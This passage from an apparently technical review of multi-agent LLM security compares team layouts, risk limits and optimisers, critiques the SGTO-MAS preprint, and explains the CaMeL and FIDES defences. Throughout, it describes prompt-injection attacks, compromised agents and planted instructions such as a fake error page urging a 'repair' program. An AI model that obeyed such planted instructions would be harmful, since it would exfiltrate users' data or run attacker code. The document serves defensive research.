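| Star, three specialists | 97.6% | 27% | 94.9 | 92.2 | 89.5 |
| Chain | 95.2% | 16% | 93.6 | 92.0 | 90.4 |
| Stepwise star | 92.9% | 3% | 92.6 | 92.3 | 92.0 |

When the weight *w* is small, the star with three specialists has the highest score. The stepwise star overtakes it when *w* reaches about 0.2, because it has 4.8 points less benign success but 24 points less harm (4.8/24 = 0.2). The chain never has the highest score, because it beats the star with three specialists only if *w* is above 0.22 and the stepwise star only if *w* is below 0.18.

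On a graph of benign success against harm, configurations with equal weighted scores lie on a straight line with slope *w*, and the configuration with the best score is on the highest such line. The line joining the other two configurations is at 95.4% benign success when harm is 16%. The chain, at 95.2%, lies just below it, so no positive *w* selects the chain. The margin is tiny. If the chain had completed 14 harmful tasks instead of 16, it would lie above the line, and some weights would select it.

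A 20% risk limit selects the chain, since the three specialists exceed the limit and nothing else within it performs as well. Requiring at least 95% benign success also selects the chain. If *w* accurately expresses what the designer cares about, skipping the chain is correct, because one of the other two options always scores higher. But designers often adjust a weight by trial and error until the result looks like a reasonable compromise. Here no weight produces one, because harm jumps from 27% to 3% as *w* changes.

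The mesh with shared memory completed 97.6% of benign tasks and 8% of harmful ones. It matches the three specialists on performance, with a harm rate 19 percentage points lower, and does better than the chain on both measures. Adding it to the comparison leaves only this mesh and the stepwise star on the front, and the weighted sum selects the mesh for any weight below about 0.95. The mesh completed two more benign tasks out of 42 than the star and five more harmful tasks out of 100, and either difference could be due to chance.

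So most of the apparent conflict between performance and security came from leaving out the most connected of the 13 options, in which every link is in use and every agent's history is visible to the others. For this model and this kind of attacker, the best compromise was not a sparse team.

### How many tests a risk limit needs

The stepwise star's 3% is an estimate from 100 tasks. Its 95% confidence interval extends up to about 8.5%, so the test does not establish that the true rate is below 5%. The chain's 16% has an upper limit of about 24.7%, so a designer who requires the upper limit to be under 20% would have to reject it. The mesh with shared memory would pass, with an upper limit of about 15%.

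To establish with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no more than 5%, the designer needs at least 59 independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that *n* trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.05, this is 0.051 for 58 trials and 0.048 for 59. If one trial fails, the designer needs 93 in total, and if three fail, 153. A 1% limit takes 299 trials without a failure. These limits are all one-sided. The one-sided upper limit for 3 failures in 100 trials is 7.6%, which is still above 5%.

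Choosing the best of several configurations makes the problem worse. Suppose 13 configurations all had a true failure rate of 7% and each went through 100 independent trials. There would be a 63% chance that at least one recorded three or fewer failures, and an optimiser would pick that one. A designer can correct for this by retesting the chosen configuration on attacks that were not used to choose it.

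Performance floors have the same weakness. The chain's 40 successes in 42 benign tasks are compatible with a true rate as low as 84%, so they don't show that it meets a floor of 95%. These intervals also account only for sampling error. They assume that the test attacks are a random sample of the attacks the system will face, but a real attacker has no reason to choose attacks at random.

### Optimisers that design the links

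Trying every layout is impractical even for small teams. Four agents have 12 possible directed links, which give 4,096 layouts, and each layout needs many test runs. Optimisers therefore often train a model to predict how well a layout will perform.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models*, adapt a technique from image generation. Their program starts with random noise and turns it into a set of links over 50 steps. At each step, it samples five candidate layouts, and a small neural network predicts each one's task success *û* and token cost *ĉ*. The program continues from the candidate with the highest value of

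w_u·û − w_c·ĉ

The resulting teams of GPT-4o-mini agents averaged 85.7% across six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The next best method, an optimiser called MaAS, averaged 84.5%, and a single model averaged 81.8%. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the new method scored 94.1%, while another optimiser, G-Designer, scored 92.1% and used 15% more tokens. Without the predictions to guide it, the new method scored 88.4%.

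Jiang, Li and colleagues describe their method as balancing robustness with performance and cost, but the formula has no term for robustness or security. They tested robustness afterwards by making one randomly chosen "non-critical" agent produce wrong outputs. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 0.3 points, compared with more than two points for a fully connected team. This is encouraging evidence about accidental faults, but an attacker would prefer to target a critical agent, and agents can check each other's answers in mathematics.

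Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, put robustness into the objective itself. Let *F*(*p*) be a team's accuracy when each agent has a probability *p* of giving a random answer in each round. The optimiser looks for the links and prompts that maximise

resilience = (1/F(0)) · ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

with a fixed number of agents and at most *m* links. Dividing by *F*(0), the accuracy without failures, means that a poor team can score well. A team that falls from 90% to an average of 72% has a resilience of 0.8. One that falls from 50% to 45% has a resilience of 0.9, though it is much less accurate throughout.

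ResMAS had the highest resilience in all 27 combinations of benchmark, team size and link limit in its main tests. Zhou and colleagues found that more links generally meant more resilience in random layouts, but the effect was small once the optimiser had arranged the links. With ten agents, raising the limit from 10 to 30 links changed resilience by less than 0.02 on all three benchmarks, and resilience fell slightly on mathematics.

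The training reward also favoured layouts that used every permitted link, so the limit worked more like a target. A layout within the limit earned its predicted resilience plus the share of permitted links it used. Going from half the links to all of them therefore added 0.5 to the reward, which is more than the gap between most of the competing designs. This may do little harm when failures are random, but if an attacker can exploit the extra links, the reward would add exposure that the objective doesn't count.

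### Optimisers that change a single agent

Two other optimisers include safety but leave the links between agents alone. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, optimise the software around a single model, which writes its prompts, calls it and interprets its answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads earlier versions of this software along with their scores and logs, then writes a new version. The search ranks versions by

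accuracy + safety − λ·tokens

where λ makes 1,000 extra tokens cost as much as one point of accuracy. The safety score is half the refusal rate on unsafe requests and half the compliance rate on harmless ones, so software that refuses everything scores only 0.5.

An earlier optimiser that rewrote the software for accuracy alone reached an accuracy of 0.478 and a safety score of 0.569. MoMHa scored higher on both, with 0.539 and 0.781. However, MoMHa also received written advice for each kind of task, so the objective isn't the only difference between the two. Removing its safety instructions lowered its safety score to 0.716. The prompt optimiser TextGrad had the best safety score of the ten baselines, at 0.747. The three safety areas had 50 test examples each, so MoMHa's lead over TextGrad amounts to about five examples and could be due to chance.

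Mukherjee and Tanjim also tried optimising in stages, first for accuracy and then for token use. This did worse than optimising for all the goals at once, because the first stage had already settled the structure of the software. Adding security to a finished team of agents might have the same problem, though token use was the only goal the experiment postponed.

*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a Pareto search to rewrite one agent's short rules for planning, using tools, checking its work and stopping, separately for each user request. The agent first attempts the request under its default rules, then makes two rounds of three attempts under revised rules. Each revision aims to improve task performance, the quality of the steps taken, or safety. The program keeps the attempts that no other attempt dominates. To choose which one to return, it discards any that did worse than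 the first attempt on task performance or safety, then prefers the one with the best steps.

The table shows results for 180 travel-planning requests with Google's Gemma-4-31B. Risk is a score from 0 to 1 for how far untrusted text influenced the agent.

| Method | Task score | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default agent, one attempt | 0.748 | 0.304 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.792 | 0.207 |
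| MOAE, balanced choice | 0.844 | 0.208 |
| MOAE, best task score | 0.871 | 0.247 |
| MOAE, lowest risk | 0.650 | 0.063 |

The last three rows come from the same search, so a deployer can change priorities without running it again. The lowest-risk choice scores well below the default agent on the task. With the two other models, MOAE's balanced choice also scored higher on the task than the weighted sum, and its risk was much lower on DeepSeek-V4-Pro but slightly higher on Qwen3. The comparison used only equal weights, so a weighted sum with better weights might have done as well.

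In 64 tests with instructions planted in tool outputs, 9.4% of the attacks succeeded against the default Qwen3 agent and none succeeded against MOAE. MOAE also completed the user's task despite the attack in 57.8% of cases, compared with 45.3% for the default agent. For a fixed system, 64 independent trials without a failure would just meet the 59-trial requirement for a 5% limit. However, MOAE chose each result from seven attempts after scoring their safety. If a discarded attempt had sent money or deleted a file, choosing a different attempt wouldn't undo it. The absence of successful attacks is therefore evidence of low risk only if every attempt runs in a sandbox and the safety scores are reliable.

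### Attacks inside the search

Some recent optimisers do expose candidate teams to hostile agents. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, search over agents, tools and links together, and give the attacker the last move. Their objective is

maximise q(a) + η·s(a*)

where *q*(*a*) is the quality of the team's work without an attack, *a** is the most harmful version of the team that the attacker can create by taking over a set number of agents, and *s*(*a**) is how safely that version behaves. This is a weighted sum that uses the worst case in place of the average.

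A designer model, GPT-5.1, proposes a team of agents. An attacker model, Qwen3-32B, then tries 25 times to find the most damaging way to rewrite one agent's instructions. The designer receives the strongest attacks and revises the team. A judge model rates safety from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. The starting teams already have filters and restrictions on each agent's tools.

| Task area | Starting team, no attack | Starting team, five strongest attacks | MaMa's team, five strongest attacks |
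| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Programming | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The quality of the work stayed about the same in travel planning and improved in the other three areas. The safer teams often had more agents than the starting teams. In many of them, one agent had to request an action, another had to draft it and a third had to approve it. The added links helped because they let an agent stop an action, whereas a link that only relays instructions gives an attacker another route.

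When Nöther and colleagues designed teams to withstand three compromised agents instead of one, quality fell in all four areas, dropping from 3.4 to 1.5 in the personal-assistant tasks. Safety scores rose in two areas and fell in the other two, though the researchers conclude that the teams were safer. The scores may not be directly comparable if each team faced as many compromised agents as its design assumed.

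Other optimisers learn mainly which messages to ignore. In an example from *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the search began with a fully connected team that included hostile agents. In the final layout, honest agents no longer read messages from hostile ones, though some hostile agents still received messages. *TodyComm* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the links from round to round. In its main setting, six agents work for four rounds, and two to four of them turn hostile without warning in the third or fourth round. This late change is closer to a real compromise because the optimiser can't exclude the same agents from the start.

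Testing a system against a hostile agent after training is weaker evidence of security than including one in the training objective. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) learns which links a team of three agents should use, then replaces one of them with an agent that gives wrong answers. Its accuracy on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions fell from 92.86% to 90.00%, while two competing methods each lost 10 percentage points. These figures are consistent with a test of 70 questions, which would mean that Agent Q-Mix lost two questions and the other methods lost seven each.

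### When the risk estimate is wrong

An optimiser that works from predictions can choose a layout that looks good only because the predictions are wrong. Jiang, Li and colleagues prove that if every layout's predicted score is within *ε* of its true score, the layout with the best prediction is at most 2*ε* worse than the true best. The chosen layout's prediction is at least as high as the true best layout's, but the first may be up to *ε* too high and the second up to *ε* too low.

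The same reasoning applies to a risk limit *r*. If the risk estimate is never wrong by more than *ε*, accepting only layouts with an estimated risk of at most *r* − *ε* keeps the true risk at or below *r*. But *ε* has to cover the largest error anywhere in the search space, while developers usually measure the average error on layouts similar to those in the training data.

Searching many layouts makes large estimation errors more likely to affect the choice. Suppose 250 layouts all have a true attack success rate of 30%, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest estimate will be about 16% on average. An optimiser with a 20% limit would accept that layout, although its true rate is ten points over the limit. Estimates that are accurate on average can still fail here because the optimiser favours layouts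 whose risk is underestimated. Searching more layouts would increase the expected error in the lowest estimate.

The graph-diffusion method makes 250 predictions for each layout it designs, and its results contain some evidence of this problem. Given five held-out layouts from the original data, the predictor picked the one with the best task performance 78.4% of the time. On layouts that the optimiser had generated, this fell to 72.8%, which is still far better than the 20% expected from guessing, so the predictions remained useful. Predictions of security might deteriorate more than these predictions of performance, because their training data has to include the attacks that matter.

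A judge model can cause the same problem even if the optimiser runs every team. MaMa's judge agreed well with human ratings on 50 sampled runs, but the search used its scores to improve the designs, so it could have favoured teams that looked safe to the judge without being safe. Nöther and colleagues also tested the final teams with fixed rules that record whether a specified harmful action took place. The teams improved on this measure too, with the success rate of targeted attacks falling from 56% to 17% in travel planning and from 47% to 25% in programming. However, programming still had the highest attack success rate of the four areas under these rules, even though the judge gave it the best score.

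### When the attacker adapts

Even a perfectly measured limit can fail if the attacker changes tactics. The optimiser chooses a configuration that does well against the attacks in its test, but the attacker can then choose a different attack that works against that configuration. For example, a team that cuts off two known hostile agents may have no protection if the attacker compromises a third. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that differences in attack success between layouts narrowed once the attacker took message routing into account. A layout chosen for its low risk against fixed attacks can therefore lose much of its advantage.

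MaMa addresses this by letting the attacker respond to each design, and much of the benefit carried over to attacks the search had not included. In travel planning, instructions planted in tool outputs succeeded 21% of the time against the starting team and 0.7% of the time against MaMa's. In programming, the rate barely changed, from 10.3% to 9.7%, and marking tool outputs as data gave a lower rate, 7.9%. The search assumed only one compromised agent, but most of the teams stayed safe with up to three. Beyond that, safety often dropped steeply.

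Even this search only approximates the worst case. The attacker had 25 attempts per design, couldn't alter tools or add links, and ran on a fairly small open model, which Nöther and colleagues chose because other models refused to write attacks. When they replaced that model with Gemma3-27B, the programming team's safety score fell from 4.63 to 4.00, while the travel-planning team's rose from 3.81 to 4.13. A stronger or less restricted attacker might find something worse, so the scores are best read as upper limits on how safe these teams would be in the true worst case.

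## A test of security-constrained agent selection: SGTO-MAS

In the June 2026 preprint on SGTO-MAS (Secure Gorilla Troops Optimization for multi-agent systems), Jamshidi proposes to remedy the added exposure of higher-performing configurations by putting security constraints in the objective, "enabling performance gains while maintaining bounded risk". For each query, the method chooses which agents from a fixed pool should answer, but it doesn't design the links between them.

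### How the method chooses a team

The program first scores the query for four threats: prompt injection, the spread of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), tool misuse and data leakage. It combines these scores into one risk level for the query, Ω, between 0 and 1. Each agent also has an exposure *E*, which estimates the risk it faces from those threats on this query, and a trust *T*, which reflects its behaviour on earlier queries. Both are between 0 and 1.

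A suitability score combines trust (*T*) and exposure (*E*) as *T*/(1 + *E*). An agent with trust 0.8 and exposure 0.6 scores 0.8/1.6 = 0.50. One with trust 0.6 and exposure 0.1 scores 0.6/1.1 = 0.55, so it ranks higher despite being less trusted. The penalty is fairly weak, because even the highest possible exposure only halves an agent's score. An agent with trust 0.9 and exposure 1 scores 0.45, which beats the 0.40 of an agent with trust 0.4 and no exposure.

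After each query, the program updates an agent's trust to

λT + (1 − λ)(S − R)

where *S* measures how well the agent followed the rules, *R* is a penalty for bad behaviour, and *λ* sets how slowly trust changes. If *λ* were 0.8, an agent with trust 0.8 that then behaved as badly as possible (*S* = 0, *R* = 1) would still have trust of 0.44. A compromised agent could therefore behave well for a while and keep much of its influence after its first attack.

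To compare whole teams, the program calculates a fitness value. The preprint's table of weights lists four rewards and five penalties:

fitness = α·(attack suppression) + β·(average trust) + γ·(past compatibility) + η·(estimated quality) − δ·(hallucination risk) − ε·(tool-misuse risk) − ζ·(leakage risk) − κ·(computing cost) − ψ·(number of agents)

SGTO-MAS combines a weighted sum with hard constraints that a team must satisfy. The team needs at least one agent that reasons about the query, one that verifies answers and one that can use tools. Its total cost must stay within a budget, and the sum of its members' exposure scores must not exceed a ceiling. If a candidate team violates a constraint, a repair step adds the missing roles or drops the least useful agents.

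Each agent's exposure depends on the agent and the query, but not on which other agents are in the team. Suppose a web reader and a code-running terminal each have an exposure of 0.2. Their total exposure is 0.4 whether or not the web reader can send text to the terminal, although that link may be what makes the pair dangerous.

#### The swarm search

The pool has 20 agents, and 859,320 teams include the required roles. SGTO-MAS searches them with a method loosely modelled on gorillas that alternate between wandering and following a leader. Each "gorilla" is a candidate team, represented by 20 numbers that determine which agents are in it. In each round, a candidate moves part of the way towards either a randomly chosen candidate or the best team so far. With 20 candidates and 30 rounds, the program evaluates about 620 teams per query, including the starting ones.

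The search relies on estimates instead of running the teams it evaluates. The 500 queries produced 2,021 agent outputs, or about four per query, so only the selected agents answered. Since each evaluation is a calculation, a computer could probably check all 859,320 teams, which would show how close the swarm gets to the best one.

The search equations also conflict with their description. Jamshidi writes that high-risk queries make the search more conservative and low-risk ones allow broader exploration, but the equations make the search more exploratory as risk rises. They multiply the pull towards the best team by 1 − Ω and the size of random moves by 1 + Ω, where Ω is the query's risk. If both start at 0.5, a risk of 0.8 gives a pull of 0.1 and random moves of 0.9, while a risk of 0.1 gives 0.45 and 0.55.

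#### Combining the answers

Once the selected agents have answered, the program measures how similar their answers are and gives more weight to agreement between trusted agents. Suppose two agents with trust 0.8 give answers with a similarity of 0.9, and a third with trust 0.2 has a similarity of only 0.3 to each of them. The plain average similarity is 0.50, but weighting each pair by the product of its trust scores raises it to 0.70. The weighting reduces the influence of an agent that already has low trust, but it gives no protection if one planted text fools both trusted agents.

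Each answer gets a final score that rises with trust in the agent, its agreement with the others and estimated quality, and falls with estimated risk. The program returns the highest-scoring answer or combines several of the best.

### What the test found

The test used 250 harmless queries and 250 adversarial ones. The 20 agents were ten reasoners, four verifiers, three tool agents and three planners, built on GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama models. Jamshidi compared SGTO-MAS with using all 20 agents, choosing agents at random, and three other ways of organising a team, including one in the style of CAMEL, a framework in which agents play assigned roles.

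| Method | Accuracy | Risk | Seconds per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGTO-MAS | 0.842 | 0.301 | 24.1 |
| All 20 agents | 0.840 | 0.389 | 36.2 |
| Debate between agents | 0.803 | 0.372 | 29.1 |
| CAMEL-style team | 0.798 | 0.385 | 28.1 |
| AutoGen-style team | 0.781 | 0.412 | 27.5 |
| Random selection | 0.745 | 0.498 | 22.8 |

SGTO-MAS selected 4.04 agents on average, matched the accuracy of the full pool, and took two-thirds as long. The difference in accuracy was one query out of 500, so it isn't evidence that the smaller teams were better. But if the figures are reliable, the other 16 agents added almost nothing to accuracy.

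These results are odd support for a trade-off between performance and security, because the most accurate method also had the lowest risk. Across the six methods, the correlation between accuracy and risk is −0.87. Jamshidi's evidence for the trade-off comes instead from three configurations of SGTO-MAS. The low-risk configuration used four agents and had a risk of 0.25, while the high-performance one used six and had a risk of 0.42. The "balanced" configuration, with a risk of 0.30, is the average over all runs.

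The result of removing the risk model from SGTO-MAS supports the same conclusion. Without it, the optimiser chose teams whose score was 2.3% higher (0.540, up from 0.528) and whose risk figure was 40% higher (0.42, up from 0.30). How far this result applies to real systems depends on what the score and the risk figure measure.

### The risk figure does not count successful attacks

The risk figure is an indicator that the program derives from the four threat categories. It isn't an observed attack success rate, so a risk of 0.301 doesn't mean that 30.1% of attacks succeeded. The preprint's threat model defines a suitable measure, the probability that the final response is unsafe, but the results don't include it.

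The indicator also hardly differs between adversarial and harmless queries. Its standard deviation over the 500 runs is 0.0215. The averages of two halves of a set can differ by at most twice the set's standard deviation, so the average risk was at most 0.043 higher for adversarial queries than for harmless ones. A measure of successful attacks should show a much larger difference unless almost every attack failed.

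Exposure is the largest of the four components of risk, contributing 0.109 on average, compared with 0.100 for hallucination, 0.050 for leakage and 0.040 for tool misuse. Choosing agents with low exposure scores will therefore lower the risk figure automatically, whether or not the chosen team is harder to attack. The components' reported standard deviations are also too small to account for that of total risk. They add up to 0.0045, which is the most the standard deviation of the sum could be, but the value reported for total risk is nearly five times as large.

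Jamshidi tested resilience separately by measuring how far attacks lowered the score. Prompt injection lowered it by 0.015, jailbreaks by 0.018 and tool misuse by 0.020. These small drops are weak evidence of security, since an agent could send a private file to an attacker without affecting how well its answer agrees with the others. The result reported for data leakage, 0.3000 ± 0.0215, is only the average risk over all runs.

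#### What "bounded" means here

Jamshidi describes risk as bounded because its average stayed near 0.30. That is a weak sense of "bounded", and the configuration with a risk of 0.42 shows that individual cases could be much worse. The average may also become less informative as teams grow, since Jamshidi and colleagues report in their study of OpenClaw that adding agents widens the gap between average and worst-case risk.

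The ceiling on summed exposure is a stronger kind of limit, but the list of optimisation parameters gives no value for it. The table of weights describes the purpose of each weight but also gives no numbers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the ceiling ever excluded a team, or how much performance the optimiser would trade for lower risk.

The high-performance configuration also had the highest fitness in any of the 500 runs, 2.77 compared with an average of 1.70. Fitness is the score that SGTO-MAS is designed to maximise, with penalties for risk already subtracted. The penalties may have made such configurations less common, but they didn't stop the riskiest of the three from scoring highest.

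### The performance score leaves out quality

The quality estimate was 0.5 in every run, as was a similar estimate of confidence. Jamshidi discloses this and doesn't treat either as evidence of reliability. But with quality fixed, the score depends only on trust, agreement and estimated risk. The agents in a "high-performance" configuration are therefore trusted, agree with each other or have low estimated risk, but they may not give better answers than those in any other configuration.

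This also explains the correlation of 0.982 between trust and score, which Jamshidi presents as evidence that trust guides good decisions. Trust is part of the score, so the two would be correlated even if trusted agents gave no better answers. Trust ranged from 0.40 to 0.82 and the score from 0.525 to 0.693, so a weight of 0.4 on trust would account for the whole range of scores.

The average score is only 0.003 above the lowest, so at least 84% of the runs scored between 0.525 and 0.545. Jamshidi reads this narrow range as a sign of stability, but it could equally mean that the score is insensitive to most differences in the queries or answers.

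Accuracy would be a better measure of performance, but the preprint doesn't list it among its recorded metrics or explain what counts as a correct response to an adversarial query. It leaves external correctness labels to future work. Until it is clear who or what judged the answers, the match between four agents and twenty is only suggestive.

### The number of agents varied, but the links did not

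The test never measured interaction density, which is central to the claim. The selected agents answered independently, and a program then combined their answers. A verifier is instructed to review another agent's response, so the agents may have a few links, but Jamshidi didn't vary them. The comparison between 4 and 20 agents is therefore about team size, and density is zero in both cases if the agents exchange no messages.

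The threat model includes a formula for attacks that travel between agents. For each pair of selected agents, it multiplies how much one depends on the other's messages by how susceptible the receiver is, and adds up the results. A team of four has 12 directed pairs and a team of 20 has 380, so if all pairs were equally risky, the risk of spread would be about 32 times as high in the larger team. Under this formula, adding a link could raise the estimated risk. But this risk isn't among the nine terms in the fitness function, so the function doesn't directly favour teams with fewer dangerous links.

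Other formulas in the threat model treat team size in conflicting ways. Tool-misuse risk is a sum over the agents, so every extra agent increases it. Injection risk is an average, so adding an agent that is as susceptible as the rest leaves it unchanged. Under the any-agent rule from the OpenClaw study, that extra agent would increase the risk. The right formula depends on what a single fooled agent can do, and the preprint's risk figure doesn't settle this.

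Even the link between team size and risk is uncertain. Using all 20 agents produced a higher risk figure than SGTO-MAS (0.389 versus 0.301), but random selection produced the highest, and its short runtime suggests that its teams were small. In a robustness test, removing an agent raised risk by 8%. Over the 500 runs, scores tended to be higher when exposure was lower (correlation −0.461), the reverse of the pattern in the three chosen configurations. That correlation is also weak evidence, because the score includes a deduction for estimated risk.

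SGTO-MAS tested larger teams in very few runs. Team sizes ranged from four to six agents, and the 500 runs produced 2,021 outputs in total, so at least 480 runs used exactly four agents. The six-agent team also conflicts with the preprint's table of roles, which gives a maximum of two reasoners, one verifier, one tool agent and one planner, or five agents in all. The same table reports an average of 0.5 planners per run, with a maximum of one and a standard deviation of 0.1, but a count that is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.5 must have a standard deviation of 0.5.

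### What survives

The formulation is still useful because it requires a designer to state which roles a team needs, how much it may cost and how much estimated exposure is acceptable. The repair step can then enforce these rules in every run. Selecting a few agents for each query is also a sensible precaution, because an agent that doesn't take part can't read a hostile document or misuse a tool. The test without the risk model shows that the penalties can change which teams the optimiser chooses, but whether this makes a real attack less likely to succeed is untested.

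Jamshidi concedes several of the weaknesses. The test used fixed models, prompts and threat patterns in a controlled setting, and the risk components and weights were chosen in advance. Jamshidi also warns against treating the correlations as causal, and identifies the step that combines answers as a bottleneck, because disrupting agreement between agents raised risk by 15% and lowered the score by 5.3%, the largest drop in the robustness tests. A single program coordinates everything, which may not work with a much larger pool of agents.

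No later work has independently replicated the SGTO-MAS results. Yang and colleagues cite SGTO-MAS in September 2026 in a list of nine narrower defences, but do not retest it. A July paper with three co-authors, *Swarm-Driven Multi-Agent Reasoning for Smart City Security* (Jamshidi, 2026), applies a different swarm method and reports that selecting agents halved the number in use while raising fitness by 11.6%. Like SGTO-MAS, it judges the selection by a fitness score. The SGTO-MAS preprint says that the program logged every selection, answer and score to support reproducibility, but its account of the experiments does not link to the logs or the code.

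### An experiment that would test the claim

Yang and colleagues recommend comparisons that change one relationship between agents at a time, because a change of architecture often alters memory, authority and monitoring as well. Of the 36 evaluation works in their audit that needed such a comparison, only 12 included one.

To test the claim about density, a researcher could take six agents and keep their models, instructions, tools and token budgets the same. A one-way ring has 6 of the 30 possible links, a density of 0.2. Adding 6 links at a time would give densities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The researcher should test many random layouts at each intermediate density and vary the attacker's position in them, so that one unlucky position doesn't determine the result. A separate comparison could change the number of agents while holding density constant.

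The researcher would test each layout on harmless tasks with known answers and on attacks with a specific goal, such as making the terminal send out a marked file. The terminal would run in a sandbox that records whether the file was sent, so the researcher would not need to estimate risk from the type of query. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 20% to 30%, the researcher would need about 290 independent attack trials at each density, and more if many trials share a layout. The claim would gain support if success on harmless tasks and attack success both rose with density. If attack success rose only when a new link shortened the route from the web reader to the terminal, designers should limit those routes instead of the total number of links.

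Testing the constraint requires a second comparison. The researcher would publish the exposure ceiling in advance, then compare teams chosen with it, teams chosen without it, and random teams with the same number of agents in each role. The random teams are needed because any small team might be harder to attack than the full pool, even if the exposure scores are useless. All three groups should face attacks that were not used to set the scores, including some from an attacker who knows how the program selects agents. The researcher should also check whether teams with a higher summed exposure are easier to attack.

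## Designs that limit what a compromised agent can do

Limits based on estimated risk fail when the estimates are wrong, and limits checked in tests can fail against new attacks. Some designs instead restrict what an agent can do regardless of its risk score. They stop untrusted text from triggering a powerful tool, keep private data away from agents that could send it out, remove links between agents, or require several agents to agree. Each relies on an assumption and has a drawback.

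### Keeping data from giving orders

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) splits the work between two models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a planner that makes the decisions without seeing what tools or outside agents return, and a quarantined model that reads that material but makes no decisions. The planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, a separate policy layer checks each tool call, including where the data in it came from.

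*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email still lets a hijacked agent send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can refuse that message because it tracks where the contents came from, and it requires no changes to the models. The paper also notes that Python features such as exceptions and reflection (a program's ability to inspect itself) make it hard to prove where information can flow.

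FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, attaches two labels to each piece of data (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dan another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

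Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with a policy. One typical rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. Another allows a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Developers can also apply the rules to parts of a call. For example, they can forbid untrusted data from influencing the choice of recipient but allow it in the message text, so that an agent can send a colleague a summary of a web page.

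An agent that reads everything soon becomes useless under these rules, because one untrusted email makes all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in named variables. The planner receives only the name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the planner needs information about the contents, it can query a quarantined model that has no tools and restrict the answer to yes or no. That answer is still untrusted, but the policy may accept it because an attacker can influence only one bit.

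An attacker's influence grows with the number of questions the planner asks. Twenty yes-or-no answers have about a million possible combinations, and an attacker who controls them all can choose any path the planner has prepared. Each path still consists of steps the planner chose, so the attacker can't write a new instruction this way.

### Where a planted instruction stops

Costa and colleagues tested single agents, but the same rules could protect the Microsoft team. Suppose the user again asks for slides on last month's papers, and the web reader opens a page with a fake error report like those Triedman and colleagues used in their attacks. The report includes an instruction for the team to run a "repair" program.

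With labels, the page enters the system as untrusted data, and the orchestrator receives only a name such as "page_1". The orchestrator then calls a quarantined model to extract the titles and authors, which go into a second untrusted variable, "papers_1". The planted text may corrupt this list, but the quarantined model has no tool to carry out the instruction.

The coder then writes the slide program from the user's request, without seeing the list. The terminal's policy requires a trusted program but allows it to process untrusted data, so the terminal runs the program on "papers_1". If the list contains the planted instruction, the instruction appears on a slide as text.

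The orchestrator might also open "page_1" and follow its instructions. Its order to run the repair program would then be labeled untrusted, and the check in front of the terminal would block it. Passing the text through three other agents first wouldn't help the attacker, because the label stays with the text.

This protection makes ordinary debugging harder. Once the slide program has processed untrusted data, its output is untrusted too. If it crashes, the coder can't read the full error message and then submit a corrected program, because the correction would also be untrusted. The coder would have to work from more limited information, such as which of five known errors occurred.

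The protection also depends on correct labels and on a policy that covers every route to a powerful tool. If the slide program treats part of its data as code, the terminal may run the attacker's text even though the check worked as designed.

### What the checks achieved and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. They used a standard attack in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 152 times against a basic agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 by hiding untrusted text, even with its policy checks switched off. A defence that discards unneeded tools before the task starts allowed 20 successes. With the policy checks on, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the basic agent.

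These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues reclassified by hand. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. In some of the reclassified cases across the defences, AgentDojo had counted an attack as successful even though the policy blocked the action. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link, or the attack changed the text of an answer but not what the agent did. The last two kinds of case don't break the guarantee, but a user might still consider them harmful.

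The test paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, for at least 576 pairings. The pairings aren't independent, because they all use the same style of attack; if they were, no successes in 576 would be more than enough to establish a 1% limit. The mechanism itself is stronger evidence, since the check doesn't depend on how persuasive a text is. An adaptive attacker would do better to look for mislabelled data or a harmful action that the policy permits, and the test included no search for either.

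The table shows the percentage of benign tasks that GPT-4o completed.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks. But it completes 34 points fewer than an unprotected agent.

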